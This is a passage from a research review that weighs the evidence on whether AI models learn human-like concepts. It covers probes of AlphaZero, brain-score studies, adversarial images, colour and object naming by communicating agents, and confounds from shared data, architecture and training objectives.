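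Measuring how much a category reveals about other things would better test the natural abstraction hypothesis. The information bottleneck, which Shani and colleagues adapted, does this by scoring a summary on how much information it gives about a separate variable. Their data contained no suitable variable, so they used distance instead. An experimenter could supply one, such as an animal's diet and habitat, and compare how much human categories and model clusters reveal about it for the same number of bits.

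### Human concepts in a chess program

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. Its training included no human games, so human data can't explain any match between its concepts and human ones.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players use. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose programmers wrote rules for scoring king safety, threats and piece mobility. The researchers added 116 of their own, including forks and pins.

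For each concept and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that kept most of its weights at zero. They compared it with a probe trained on the raw board and with one trained to predict random numbers. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network than from the board, so the network had partly computed them. A second training run developed the concepts in much the same way. Early in training, piece count was the main predictor of AlphaZero's evaluations, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

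This is some of the best evidence for human-compatibility, since AlphaZero and human players have very different designs and experience. But they share a goal and an environment, and Stockfish's programmers kept the concepts that help win games. The probes also recovered the concepts only partially. McGrath and colleagues stress that probing shows correlation, not causation, so AlphaZero may choose its moves using something that merely correlates with king safety.

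### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked instead for concepts that AlphaZero has but people lack. They searched for directions in the network's activity that separate the line of play it chooses from an inferior one. They kept only directions that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that accounted for something in AlphaZero's games absent from human games. To test whether the network used these concepts, they strengthened a concept in its activity and checked the effect on its moves.

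Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in some of them, and attempted positions they hadn't seen. All four improved, as Wentworth would expect if these are natural concepts that people hadn't yet discovered.

This result is weaker support than it seems. The filter removed concepts that the weaker network couldn't learn, so the experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts but doesn't show how many they can't. Grandmasters also have exceptional chess knowledge to build on. With only four players, it is hard to tell whether they learned the concept or got used to AlphaZero's style of play. A control group could study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions and then take the same final test. If the concept matters, this group should improve less.

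Even a clean result would show only that people can form these concepts. Chess players had centuries to find them on their own and apparently didn't, which counts against convergence. To estimate the size of the gap between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones, an experimenter would have to sample AlphaZero's concepts by how much its play depends on them, without filtering out those that are hard to teach, and report the share that players fail to learn.

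### Comparisons with brain recordings

Brain scans let researchers compare models with people without relying on what people say or choose. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood flow while someone reads, listens or watches a film. Researchers give a model the same material and fit a linear formula that uses the model's activity to predict the response at each point in the brain. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is called the "brain score".

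If the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right and extends to brains, the factors that make models converge should also raise their brain scores. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used 25 studies published since 2023 to check this prediction for three factors that Huh and colleagues had linked to convergence.

| Factor | Findings in favour | Findings against |
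|---|---|---|
| Size and capability | Scores rise with the logarithm of model size | The rise shrinks or reverses after a correction for the number of units; 100 million words of training do nearly as well as billions |
| Range of tasks | Training on many kinds of instruction raises scores by 6% on average | Another study found no gain among models of equal size |
| Types of input | Models that combine text, images, video or sound do better, mainly in higher-level regions | One study found no advantage in visual areas |

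López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally, but not uniformly, support the prediction. That seems fair for types of input but too generous for model size. A wider model gives the formula more numbers, which can improve the fit even if the model learned nothing relevant in training. Yi-Chien Lin and colleagues, whose study supplied the correction in the table, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions and found that the part of the score due to training may even fall as models grow. Width inflated the similarity between pairs of models in much the same way.

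Brain scores also depend on how flexible the comparison is. Du and colleagues compared their dimensions with scans of people looking at photographs. When they compared patterns of similarity, GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as those from human judgements, and Gemini's about 85%. When they fitted a formula to each point in the brain, the figures rose to 90% for GPT-3.5 and nearly 100% for Gemini. A fitted formula, like a joining layer between two networks, can mix a model's variables in any proportions, so a high score obtained this way is evidence of shared information rather than shared concepts.

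### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a photograph with small changes calculated to make a network misclassify it. In a well-known example from 2014, a network labels a panda as a gibbon after changes that people can't see. If the network had the human concept of a panda, such small changes shouldn't alter its label. Adversarial images are the standard counterexample to the claim that models learn human concepts, because they show what a network relies on.

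In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that a network can learn useful patterns from the changes. They altered photographs so that a network classified a dog as a cat, for example. They then labelled each photograph with its new class and trained a new network only on these images. To a person, almost every label was wrong. Yet the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the invisible patterns must help to predict what a photograph shows. This is direct evidence that networks use predictive features that people don't.

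However, adversarial changes can also influence people. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 256. The effect was small, whereas the same changes reliably fool networks. In the same year, Guy Gaziv and colleagues designed new alterations using networks trained to resist adversarial images. These alterations were still modest but often changed which category people saw. Training for resistance therefore seems to bring a network's features closer to human ones.

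Making networks larger helps when they are trained this way, but accuracy improves slowly. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on attacked versions of a standard set of small images, where accuracy on the unaltered images is close to 100%. They projected that accuracy on the attacked images would level off at about 90% with larger networks and more data. They estimated that people would also get about 90% right, because some of the alterations change what the image shows.

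If the gap between models and people closes only after adversarial training, that is weak evidence that models learn human concepts, since the hypothesis predicts that capable learners will find those concepts without such training. But image classifiers learn from a narrow task, which does not penalise fragile features that predict the label. A fairer test would attack general-purpose models of increasing capability that have had no adversarial training, and count an error only when people still see the original object.

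## Do artificial agents that invent a language divide the world as humans do?

Artificial agents that invent words for colours develop vocabularies about as efficient as human ones, but they draw the boundaries between colours in noticeably different places. Agents that invent words for photographs can communicate almost perfectly without naming the objects in them.

Most of the models compared with people so far learned from human text or labels, but agents can invent a language without ever seeing a human word. Researchers can also read the agents' categories directly from their words, without a probe or an autoencoder.

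### The signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic set-up in 1969. A speaker sees an object and sends one symbol from a fixed list. A listener receives the symbol and picks an object, and both agents earn a reward if the choice is right. The symbols mean nothing at first. If the speaker happens to send symbol 7 for a red chip and the listener picks red, training makes both choices slightly more likely. After many thousands of rounds, symbol 7 may come to mean "red".

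Some versions also reward near misses. In *Learning Approximate and Exact Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the speaker has to convey a number, and the reward depends on how close the listener's guess is. Some numbers come up more often than others, as they do in ordinary life. Choices about what counts as close and what comes up often can shape the words that agents invent.

Colour is the main test case because the human data are unusually good. The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 unwritten languages name the same 330 colour chips. The languages differ in how many colour terms they have and where the boundaries between terms lie, but their divisions of colour resemble each other far more than random divisions would.

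### What a word costs

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, propose that languages balance the complexity of a vocabulary against its accuracy. Perception is noisy, so they treat the speaker's meaning M as a spread of probabilities over the possible colours U, centred on the colour the speaker saw. If W is the word, the best vocabulary minimises

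I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

The first term is complexity, the number of bits the word carries about the speaker's meaning. The second is accuracy, the number of bits it carries about the actual colour. The weight β sets how much accuracy counts relative to complexity.

Suppose there are four equally common colours: light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue. The speaker always gets the hue right but is only 75% sure of the shade.

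| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Score at β = 2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Light" and "dark" | 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A word for each colour | 2 | 1.19 | −0.38 |

A vocabulary of "red" and "blue" is as complex as one of "light" and "dark" but far more accurate. A vocabulary with a separate word for each of the four colours is better only if β is above about 5.3.

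Zaslavsky and colleagues found that human colour vocabularies are close to optimal in this sense, and that much of the variation between languages corresponds to different values of β. A vocabulary can therefore be efficient at any level of complexity, from one word to hundreds.

The trade-off resembles the test of abstractability, but accuracy here concerns the colour in front of the speaker, not anything far away. Colour words might be useful because they reveal whether a fruit is ripe, for example, and the formula leaves that out.

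### Agents that name colours

In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) gave the listener only the speaker's word and had it pick one of the 330 chips. The agents could use up to 50 words. If the listener picked a chip at distance d from the right one, both agents received a reward of e^(−0.001d²), which is 0.90 at a distance of 10 and 0.08 at a distance of 50. They measured distance in CIELAB, colour coordinates designed so that pairs of colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people.

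The team also added random noise to the colours before the speaker saw them. More noise led to fewer words, so 250 runs produced vocabularies of many sizes. The listener lost about as much information with these vocabularies as with human languages that have the same number of terms.

The boundaries matched less well. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely two groupings of the chips agree. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

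| Number of colour terms | Two human languages | Two separate pairs of agents | Agents and humans | Clustering algorithm and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The algorithm in the last column groups chips that are close together in CIELAB, without any agents or words. It matched human languages better than the agents did at every vocabulary size. So there is no sign that playing the game made the agents' categories more like human ones than grouping by colour coordinates alone would have.

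Agents with few words also failed to separate light from dark, which is thought to be the first distinction human languages make. As the agents' vocabularies grew, new words tended to split existing categories, as in human languages, but in a different order.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) used an easier game in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*. The listener saw two color chips and had to work out which one the speaker meant. The speaker had 1,024 possible words, enough to give each chip its own. In all 60 successful games, the vocabulary was nearly as accurate as its complexity allowed. Complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, nearly the same range as in human languages.

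This happened even though a more complex vocabulary could have made the agents more accurate. In the version where the two chips had to be at least as far apart as a typical pair, the most successful agents used 2.7 bits and were right 98.8% of the time. The simplest vocabulary with perfect accuracy that the team could construct by clustering used 3.75 bits.

The match depended on the agents sending one word at a time. Chaabouni and colleagues also trained agents that could send blends, such as mostly one word with a little of another, but tested them with single words. The more blending the team allowed in training, the more complex the vocabularies became, and at the highest setting they were no longer efficient. Making the two chips more alike also raised complexity, but complexity stayed within the human range and efficiency did not fall.

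Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming is a general property of communication with discrete symbols and doesn't depend on human biology. That may well be true, but it's a much weaker claim than saying that the agents have human colour categories.

### Efficient vocabularies that no one speaks

*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) shows that a colour vocabulary can be efficient without resembling a human one. The researchers generated 800 artificial vocabularies by picking three to ten colour chips at random as category centres and assigning other colours mostly to nearby centres. Nearly all were highly efficient, and on average they were more efficient than human languages, but 38% did not closely resemble any language in the World Color Survey.

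Near-optimal efficiency is therefore easy to achieve and is weak evidence of where the boundaries lie. This probably also explains why the categories of Chaabouni's agents "depart to some extent" from human ones, as Chaabouni's team wrote in a supplement that Carlsson and colleagues quote.

The categories in these random vocabularies were also convex, meaning roughly that any colour between two members of a category belongs to it too. A network learned the random vocabularies just as easily as human ones. So neither convexity nor ease of learning distinguishes the human categories from the random ones, although some researchers have suggested that human colour categories are common because convex categories are easy to learn.

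### Passing a vocabulary through generations

Human languages have also passed through many generations of learners, each of whom heard only some of the possible examples. Carlsson and colleagues added this process to the game. Each new speaker learned from 300 colour–name pairs produced by the previous speaker, played the game with a new listener, and then produced examples for the next generation. They repeated this for up to 250 generations.

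| What the agents did | Resulting vocabularies |
|---|---|
| Learned from earlier generations but never played together | Efficient but often too simple; about 6% had a single word for every colour |
| Played together for one generation | Often more complex than any human language in the survey |
| Both | Efficient, within the human range of complexity, and more like human languages than the random vocabularies were |

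The full process kept vocabularies within the human range even when the agents had 100 words available. It also made efficient vocabularies that were unlike any human one more similar to human ones. Their average distance from the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25 (0 means identical), and their efficiency improved slightly. With three terms, the agents usually arrived at a vocabulary like those of real languages, although the mathematically optimal one looks different.

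This is the best match that colour-naming agents have produced without training on the efficiency formula. But the middle row conflicts with Chaabouni and colleagues' result, since their agents stayed within the human range without passing the language down through generations. The two experiments suggest that the outcome depends on the details of the simulation, contrary to what Chaabouni and colleagues had argued.

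The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a similar balance in experiments with artificial languages. Words with reusable parts appear only when learners need the language to be compressible and speakers need it to express many different things. If human categories require both pressures, agreement between people and agents depends partly on a pressure that is absent for agents that never teach a successor.

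### Language models with made-up words

In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) ran the generations experiment with language models. They first asked 39 models to name the 330 chips in English, giving the colours as red, green and blue values. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English speakers, but many others did poorly, including some very large ones. A few produced categories that were closer to those of other languages in the survey than to those of English.

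The main experiment began with a random vocabulary. A model received a few dozen examples that each paired three numbers with a made-up word such as "tovo", with no mention of colour. It then named all 330 chips, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next generation. J. Xu and colleagues had done the same with people in 2013 and found that the vocabularies came to resemble real languages.

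The four models that Imel and Zaslavsky tested all moved towards efficient vocabularies, and made most of that progress within about four generations. Only Gemini 2.0 covered the human range of complexity, while the others settled on simpler systems. Shifting Gemini's categories around the colour wheel made them less efficient and less like human ones, so compactness and size alone don't explain the match. This check was less conclusive for the other three models.

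Imel and Zaslavsky argue that the models have a human-like bias towards efficient categories and aren't just repeating their training text. The made-up words rule out the simplest kind of copying. But a model trained on many web pages with colour codes could recognise the three numbers as a colour and use human categories.

Two of Imel and Zaslavsky's results make this more plausible. When they described the colours in CIELAB coordinates, which fit human vision better but are much rarer online, every model struggled to match English. When they replaced the colours with circles of different sizes, each with a spoke at a different angle, Gemini had difficulty with the numbers describing the circles and needed pictures. They suggest that probably no text online connects those numbers with a visible shape. With pictures, however, Gemini's categories became more compact over the generations, which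 is some evidence of a general bias.

These models were current in 2025, so the limits of the other three may not apply to newer ones. But more capable models would still have the problem of human training data. *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) uses small networks instead. It first teaches them a set of colour words, then lets them adapt the set in a game. This is a good way to study how use changes a vocabulary, but it can't show which words the agents would have invented.

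### How much comes from human eyes?

The small agents saw no human words, but the experiments built in features of human colour vision. In all three small-agent experiments, the speaker received each colour as three CIELAB coordinates. Kågebäck's and Carlsson's teams also used CIELAB distances to set the rewards, and the accuracy term in the trade-off assumes that nearby CIELAB colours are easily confused. Describing a light's full spectrum takes far more than three numbers. Human eyes discard most of this information, and CIELAB discards it in the same way.

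The space is also irregular in shape, because the most saturated colours lie further from grey for some hues than for others. This makes some groupings tighter, which is probably why shifting human colour categories around the wheel makes them less efficient. The clustering results fit this explanation, since the algorithm used only CIELAB distances.

*Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (2013) reaches a similar view from a simulation, attributing shared patterns in colour naming to a bias in human perception that cultural transmission magnifies. If that is right, agents should develop roughly human colour words if they have human-like eyes, but not otherwise.

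The choice of colours matters as well. Kågebäck's and Chaabouni's teams showed each of the 330 chips equally often, and every chip was as saturated as possible for its hue and lightness, whereas a forest contains a lot of green and brown and very little bright purple. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) identifies what people need to talk about as a second influence on their colour words. Kågebäck and colleagues suggest that this influence might explain why their agents missed the distinction between light and dark. Chaabouni and colleagues repeated their experiment with some colours more common than others and still got efficient vocabularies, but efficiency is the easiest part of the match to obtain.

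A uniform set of chips is also an odd test for natural abstractions because, like the random board in the pixel game, it has no clusters for the agents to discover. Its only structure is the shape that human vision gives the space. The agents' success or failure at matching human languages is therefore weak evidence for or against the hypothesis.

A more useful experiment would show agents coloured objects whose hidden properties matter, such as fruit that may be ripe or poisonous. Some pairs of agents would have human-like colour sensors, and others would sense ultraviolet or many narrow bands of light. If the hypothesis is right, capable agents with different sensors should invent words that group the objects in the same way, even if their words for plain colour chips differ. Comparing the agents' groupings with those of a clustering algorithm that uses the same sensor data would show whether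 communication had contributed anything. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports colour categories in a network that never played a language game, which supports including this control.

### Talking about noise

Photographs of objects might be a better test, since the world does contain separate kinds of object. In 2017, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues had two neural networks play a signalling game with photographs. Both networks saw the same two pictures, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and the speaker had to indicate which was the target. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated the experiment with 463 kinds of object and a vocabulary of 100 symbols.

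In 96 of 100 runs, the agents learned to communicate. The speaker and listener then represented the similarities between pictures in almost the same way (a correlation of 0.98), but each agent's similarities matched those in the original input much less closely (0.33). In the four failed runs, the agents agreed much less with each other (0.39), and their representations stayed closer to the input.

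The agents' representations of pictures of the same kind of object became less similar to each other, so the agents had not simply come to ignore the differences between one beaver and another. The similarity between the speaker's representations of two avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while the similarity between its representations of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

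To test whether objects mattered at all, the researchers replaced the pictures with lists of random numbers. The table shows how often the listener picked the right list. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Game used in training | Same pictures for both agents | Different pictures of the same objects | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

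A simple code could produce this result. For example, the speaker could send "A" if the target has the higher value on some measurement, such as brightness in one corner, and "B" if it has the lower. This code works for images of beavers, bayonets and noise, though neither symbol refers to a kind of object.

As evidence for such a code, Bouchacourt and Baroni report that swapping the target changed the speaker's preferred symbol for over 99% of random pairs. This alone isn't convincing, because agents that used 100 fixed names equally often would also name the two inputs differently in 99% of pairs. Bouchacourt and Baroni also saw the same patterns with only two symbols, which is stronger evidence. If the symbols were fixed names, two random inputs would share a name at least half the time, and the agents could be right no more than 75% of the time.

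Lazaridou's team had anticipated part of the problem, so they designed the second game in the table to show the speaker and listener different pictures of the same two kinds of object. This makes a corner's brightness much less useful. But only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, and even those agents' similarities had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.40 with the input.

The result is even more striking because the agents saw the pictures through a network that had already learned to sort photographs into human-labelled classes. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) notes that this is common practice in such experiments. So if agents in a game like this did name beavers, the human labels might be the reason.

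The two agents whose correlation was 0.98 learned together and earned rewards only when they understood each other, so they had reason to agree even on something arbitrary. Evidence for the hypothesis would have to come from agreement between pairs that trained separately, which the third column of Kågebäck and colleagues' table measures.

### When the game requires general concepts

Telling two pictures apart is a narrow task, and Wentworth's claim applies only to learners under pressure to become generally capable. Several experiments have modified the game to add some of that pressure.

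In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021), the speaker has to describe a set of objects that share a concept, and the listener has to recognise members it may never have seen, so describing a quirk of one picture doesn't help. The paper argues that this pushes agents towards general concepts, whereas without some careful pressure they usually develop codes that work but make no sense to people.

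How often agents can communicate may have a similar effect. In *Generalizing Emergent Communication* (Unger and Bruni, 2020), one agent guided another through a simple grid world. The messages became more abstract when the agents could communicate less often, presumably because each message had to remain useful for longer.

The details of the game also determine what the words leave out. *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019) compares two games in which a speaker describes a set of objects. In one, the listener has to pick the set from a line-up, and in the other it has to rebuild the set. The researchers infer that speakers in the two games encode different things. They saw no clear pattern in the invented languages, yet new listeners who learned from 80% of the sets could interpret descriptions of the rest. A language can therefore be systematic even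 if people can't read it, which is closer to a failure of human-compatibility than to a lack of abstraction.

In these experiments, if the experimenter picks sets that fit a human concept and rewards agents for describing them, a word for that concept shows only that the agents learned the task. A test of whether agents divide the world as humans do needs a pressure to generalise that doesn't come from the experimenter's choice of sets.

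In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) distinguish success at a task from general informativeness. In their example, a passenger has two words to help an inattentive driver keep the car straight. The most useful words are "straight" and "veering". If the acceptable range covers a tenth of all steering angles, and all angles are equally likely, these words carry 0.47 bits about the angle. "Left" and "right" carry one bit and would help with many other tasks, but they are useless for this one.

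Tucker and colleagues therefore rewarded agents for succeeding at the task, letting the listener reconstruct what the speaker saw, and keeping the vocabulary simple. Rewarding reconstruction helped the agents learn faster and handle unfamiliar kinds of input. Limiting complexity brought their words closer to human ones, both for colours and for objects in photographs.

This fits the hypothesis better than the noise result does, because neither pressure involves a human concept. For colours, though, the training objective contains the same trade-off that Zaslavsky, a co-author of the paper, had already used to describe human languages, so some resemblance was to be expected. The photographs are more interesting. One could test whether the agents' words reflect the objects themselves by repeating that experiment with a vision system never trained on human labels, and then testing the agents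 on random numbers, where they should fail if they really name objects.

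## Could something other than the world explain the agreement?

Models may agree because of human influence rather than because the world has natural abstractions. Most large models learned from data that people wrote or selected, and many share a design and a training objective. Researchers have also searched them mainly for concepts that already had names. There is evidence for each of these confounds. Tests on scientific data reduce human influence, but none removes all of the confounds.

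### Data that people made

People have already sorted the world into human concepts in the text that models are trained on. A caption mentions the dog but not the texture of the pavement, and people mostly photograph things they have words for. A network that only modeled such data well would learn many human categories, whether or not those categories are natural.

Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, studied where a text-to-image program's human-like concepts come from. The program's text encoder comes from CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text. A second network uses the encoder's output to turn random noise into a picture over 50 steps. The researchers entered 1,000 nouns, such as "bear", and trained linear probes at each stage to predict how people had rated each object on 229 questions,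 such as whether it is dangerous.

The probes' average error was lowest at the output of the text encoder. Their error on the image network's output rose over the early steps and then levelled off. Probes also did better on questions like "do you love it?" than on physical ones like "does it have corners?", which is surprising for a program that generates images. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the human-like meaning comes from CLIP and that the rest of the program only renders it.

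The test favoured the text encoder, though, because its input was a noun. People had already put the object in a category, and the encoder only had to supply what usually goes with the word. They also checked which pairs of questions were related, both in people's ratings and in the probes, and here the image network did better. The two matched for 76% of pairs in the image network's output and 65% in the text encoder.

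An experimenter could remove this confound by training an image generator without any text, on pictures from a camera that records at random times. The test images also matter because, as Bangachev and colleagues point out, a representation depends on the input as well as the model. If every test photograph shows one object in the centre, two models may look more alike than they would on ordinary scenes.

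### Networks built alike

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested how much of the similarity between models comes from their design alone. They gave 14 language models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. For each of the 91 pairs of models, they compared the two models' activity at the last token of every problem. They then repeated the comparison with untrained networks with random weights.

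| Measure | Untrained networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |

They conclude that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture and that training makes models less similar. This would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that agreement comes from learning.

The comparison is less clear than it appears in the table. For trained models, Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers, 0.875 in the layers before the model settles on an answer, and 0.274 in the layers after that. They don't state which layers the 0.612 covers, but it may average layers that agree with layers that don't. In that case, training could have increased agreement in the middle of the network and reduced it near the end. Late layers could also differ simply because they prepare the next token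 and the model families divide text into tokens differently.

Untrained networks can agree because a network with random weights still tends to respond similarly to similar inputs. Two problems that share most of their words will produce similar activity in many networks. This similarity comes from the data, and no network had to learn it. Experimenters should therefore run the same inputs through untrained versions of each network and count only the agreement beyond what those versions show. Some earlier results pass a check of this kind. For example, Riechers and colleagues didn't find the geometry of belief states in untrained networks. Comparisons between image and language models are also less vulnerable to this problem, because a photograph and its caption share no pixels or words.

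### Does CKA measure reasoning?

Usama and Chang claim more broadly that language models agree on how to represent a problem but not on how to reason about it. They found a higher CKA on problems that at most four models solved (0.897) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830), and they point to the drop in the later layers. They also trained a probe to predict from one model's activity whether that model would answer correctly. The probe was 66% accurate on other models, but deleting the information it used changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test.

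CKA can't support this conclusion because it compares how two models arrange a set of problems, not the steps they take to solve them. Two models could follow the same steps and still arrange the problems differently. Usama and Chang acknowledge that CKA can change when a model's behaviour doesn't. Their scores also lack the correction for chance that Gröger and colleagues introduced.

The difference in agreement between hard and easy problems also varies by subject. It was 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 in common sense and −0.122 in mathematics, where models agreed more on the easy problems. The average across the four subjects is 0.02, less than a third of the 0.067 for all the problems together. Part of the overall difference may therefore come from the different mix of subjects in the hard and easy groups.

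The probe result is weak because always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time. The probe also predicts success, which a model doesn't need to represent to reason, just as a student can answer exam questions without knowing which ones are hard. To test for shared reasoning, an experimenter could change an intermediate result inside each model, such as a subtotal in an arithmetic problem, and see whether the answers change in the same way.

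### Shared objectives

Training two models to predict the next word can lead both to keep the same information, even if a learner with a different task would discard it. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) compared models on astronomical data and found signs that the training target matters. Nearest-neighbour overlap rose with model size in 51 of 69 comparisons outside the DINOv3 family of vision models, but in only 9 of 27 within it.

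The smaller DINOv3 models were students trained to imitate one very large teacher model. The larger students were more similar to the teacher but less similar to the other families, although they encoded the physical properties of galaxies at least as well. They seem to have been converging on the teacher rather than on whatever the other families shared. Borrell and colleagues caution that the DINOv3 models also differ in other aspects of their training.

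A training objective can also make up for a difference in architecture. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Some architectures guarantee that rotating the atoms rotates the predicted forces and leaves the predicted energy unchanged. Orb V3 models lack this guarantee, but some were trained with a penalty that encouraged the same behaviour. Their representations closely resembled those of the networks with the guarantee, while those of Orb V3 models trained without the penalty did so only weakly.

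To test whether a shared objective explains the agreement, researchers can train networks of one design on the same data with different objectives. If it does, these networks should differ about as much as networks that also differ in design.

### Looking for concepts with names

In Braunstein and colleagues' study, 99.7% of the probes on the finished image code predicted people's ratings better than chance, but they tested only questions that people thought to ask. If linear probes can read "dangerous" and "shiny", another could read any weighted sum of the two, as with the gear's speed and temperature. The successes therefore don't show that the network divides objects up as people do.

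Researchers also select concepts after finding them, as Schut and colleagues did when they filtered AlphaZero's. As with chess, the remedy is to take an unfiltered sample of the model's features, scramble some of them, and have people try to name them all without knowing that some are scrambled. The share of real features they couldn't name would show how much the usual search misses, and the share of scrambled features they named would show how readily people find meaning in noise.

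### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific data contain fewer everyday human categories. Edamadaka and colleagues compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, while others take strings of letters that describe which atoms are bonded. The comparison also included general-purpose language models.

Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model. Models that read molecules as strings also agreed with models that read atomic positions. Their agreement on small molecules was higher than any Edamadaka and colleagues knew of between language and vision models. They explain that these molecules were near their lowest-energy shapes, so the strings already contained most of the information in the positions. The two kinds of model therefore received nearly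 the same information in different formats, which makes their agreement less surprising.

Training data and architecture still affected the representations. On materials like those in the training data, models with the same training set resembled each other more than models with the same architecture. On unfamiliar molecules, the models grouped by architecture. Nearly all of them performed poorly on these molecules, and their representations were similar because they lacked the same information, so high agreement can be a sign of shared failure. The model MACE-OFF was a partial exception to the trend of stronger models agreeing more, since it predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other strong models.

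Training data may also explain part of the trend in materials. The best model and many of the others had trained on the collection that supplied the test structures, which could both improve a model's predictions and make it more like the best one. The energies came from density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. Models that learned from those energies could have converged on the approximation as well as on matter itself. The approximation can't explain their agreement with string models, which didn't train on such energies.

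### The same galaxies through different telescopes

Astronomers often have several independent observations of one galaxy. Borrell and colleagues used ground-based images, infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, and spectra, which record how much light arrives at each wavelength. They tested eleven families of models, only two of them trained mainly on astronomical data. They used linear probes to measure how well each model encoded a galaxy's stellar mass, its rate of star formation, and its redshift, the stretching of its light that astronomers use to estimate distance.

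Models that encoded these physical properties better also agreed more about which galaxies were neighbours. This held even between models of images and a model trained only on spectra. When the team deleted the directions that the physical probes used, similarity fell in all 21 pairs of models tested, whereas deleting random directions didn't lower it. The physical properties therefore seem to account for some of the agreement.

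However, some of the shared structure may come from the telescopes. In all the models, the directions for mass and redshift were related. Borrell and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fact that telescopes miss faint galaxies, so the distant ones in the sample tend to be massive. Models could agree on that pattern even if it isn't true of galaxies in general.

*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to every layer of 36 models. All 139 comparisons showed more neighbour overlap than chance. Shuffling the galaxies or replacing the representations with random numbers brought the overlap to about zero, but removing the effects of brightness, colour and redshift left it largely intact. Larger models didn't agree more once the team accounted for width and design.

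In 103 of the 139 comparisons, the team ran the same network, with identical weights, on images from two surveys. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether different learners agree. Random numbers are also a weaker control than an untrained network, which would preserve some of the similarity between the images.

Duraphe and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict redshift from one survey and applied it unchanged to the other. Within a survey, the average R² was 0.50. Across surveys, every score was negative, with a median of −1.43, which is worse than guessing the average redshift for every galaxy. They conclude that models can arrange the same galaxies similarly without encoding their physical properties the same way across surveys.

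This was a strict test. If a probe with an R² of 0.50 makes an additional constant error of 1.4 standard deviations, its score drops to about −1.46. Infrared and visible images of a galaxy have different colours, which could easily cause such an offset even if both representations contained the redshift. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires only that one learner's latent determine the other's, not that the same formula work for both. A more relevant test would fit a simple conversion between the surveys on some galaxies and check it on the rest.

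Other confounds remain in the galaxy studies. Most of the image models were trained on everyday photographs, and Borrell and colleagues converted the telescope data to three-colour images to suit those models, which discards some of what made the data different.

### What would the models be representing?

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that agreement between models can't by itself establish what those models represent. They are responding to Huh and colleagues' suggestion that models converge because they all approximate one underlying reality.

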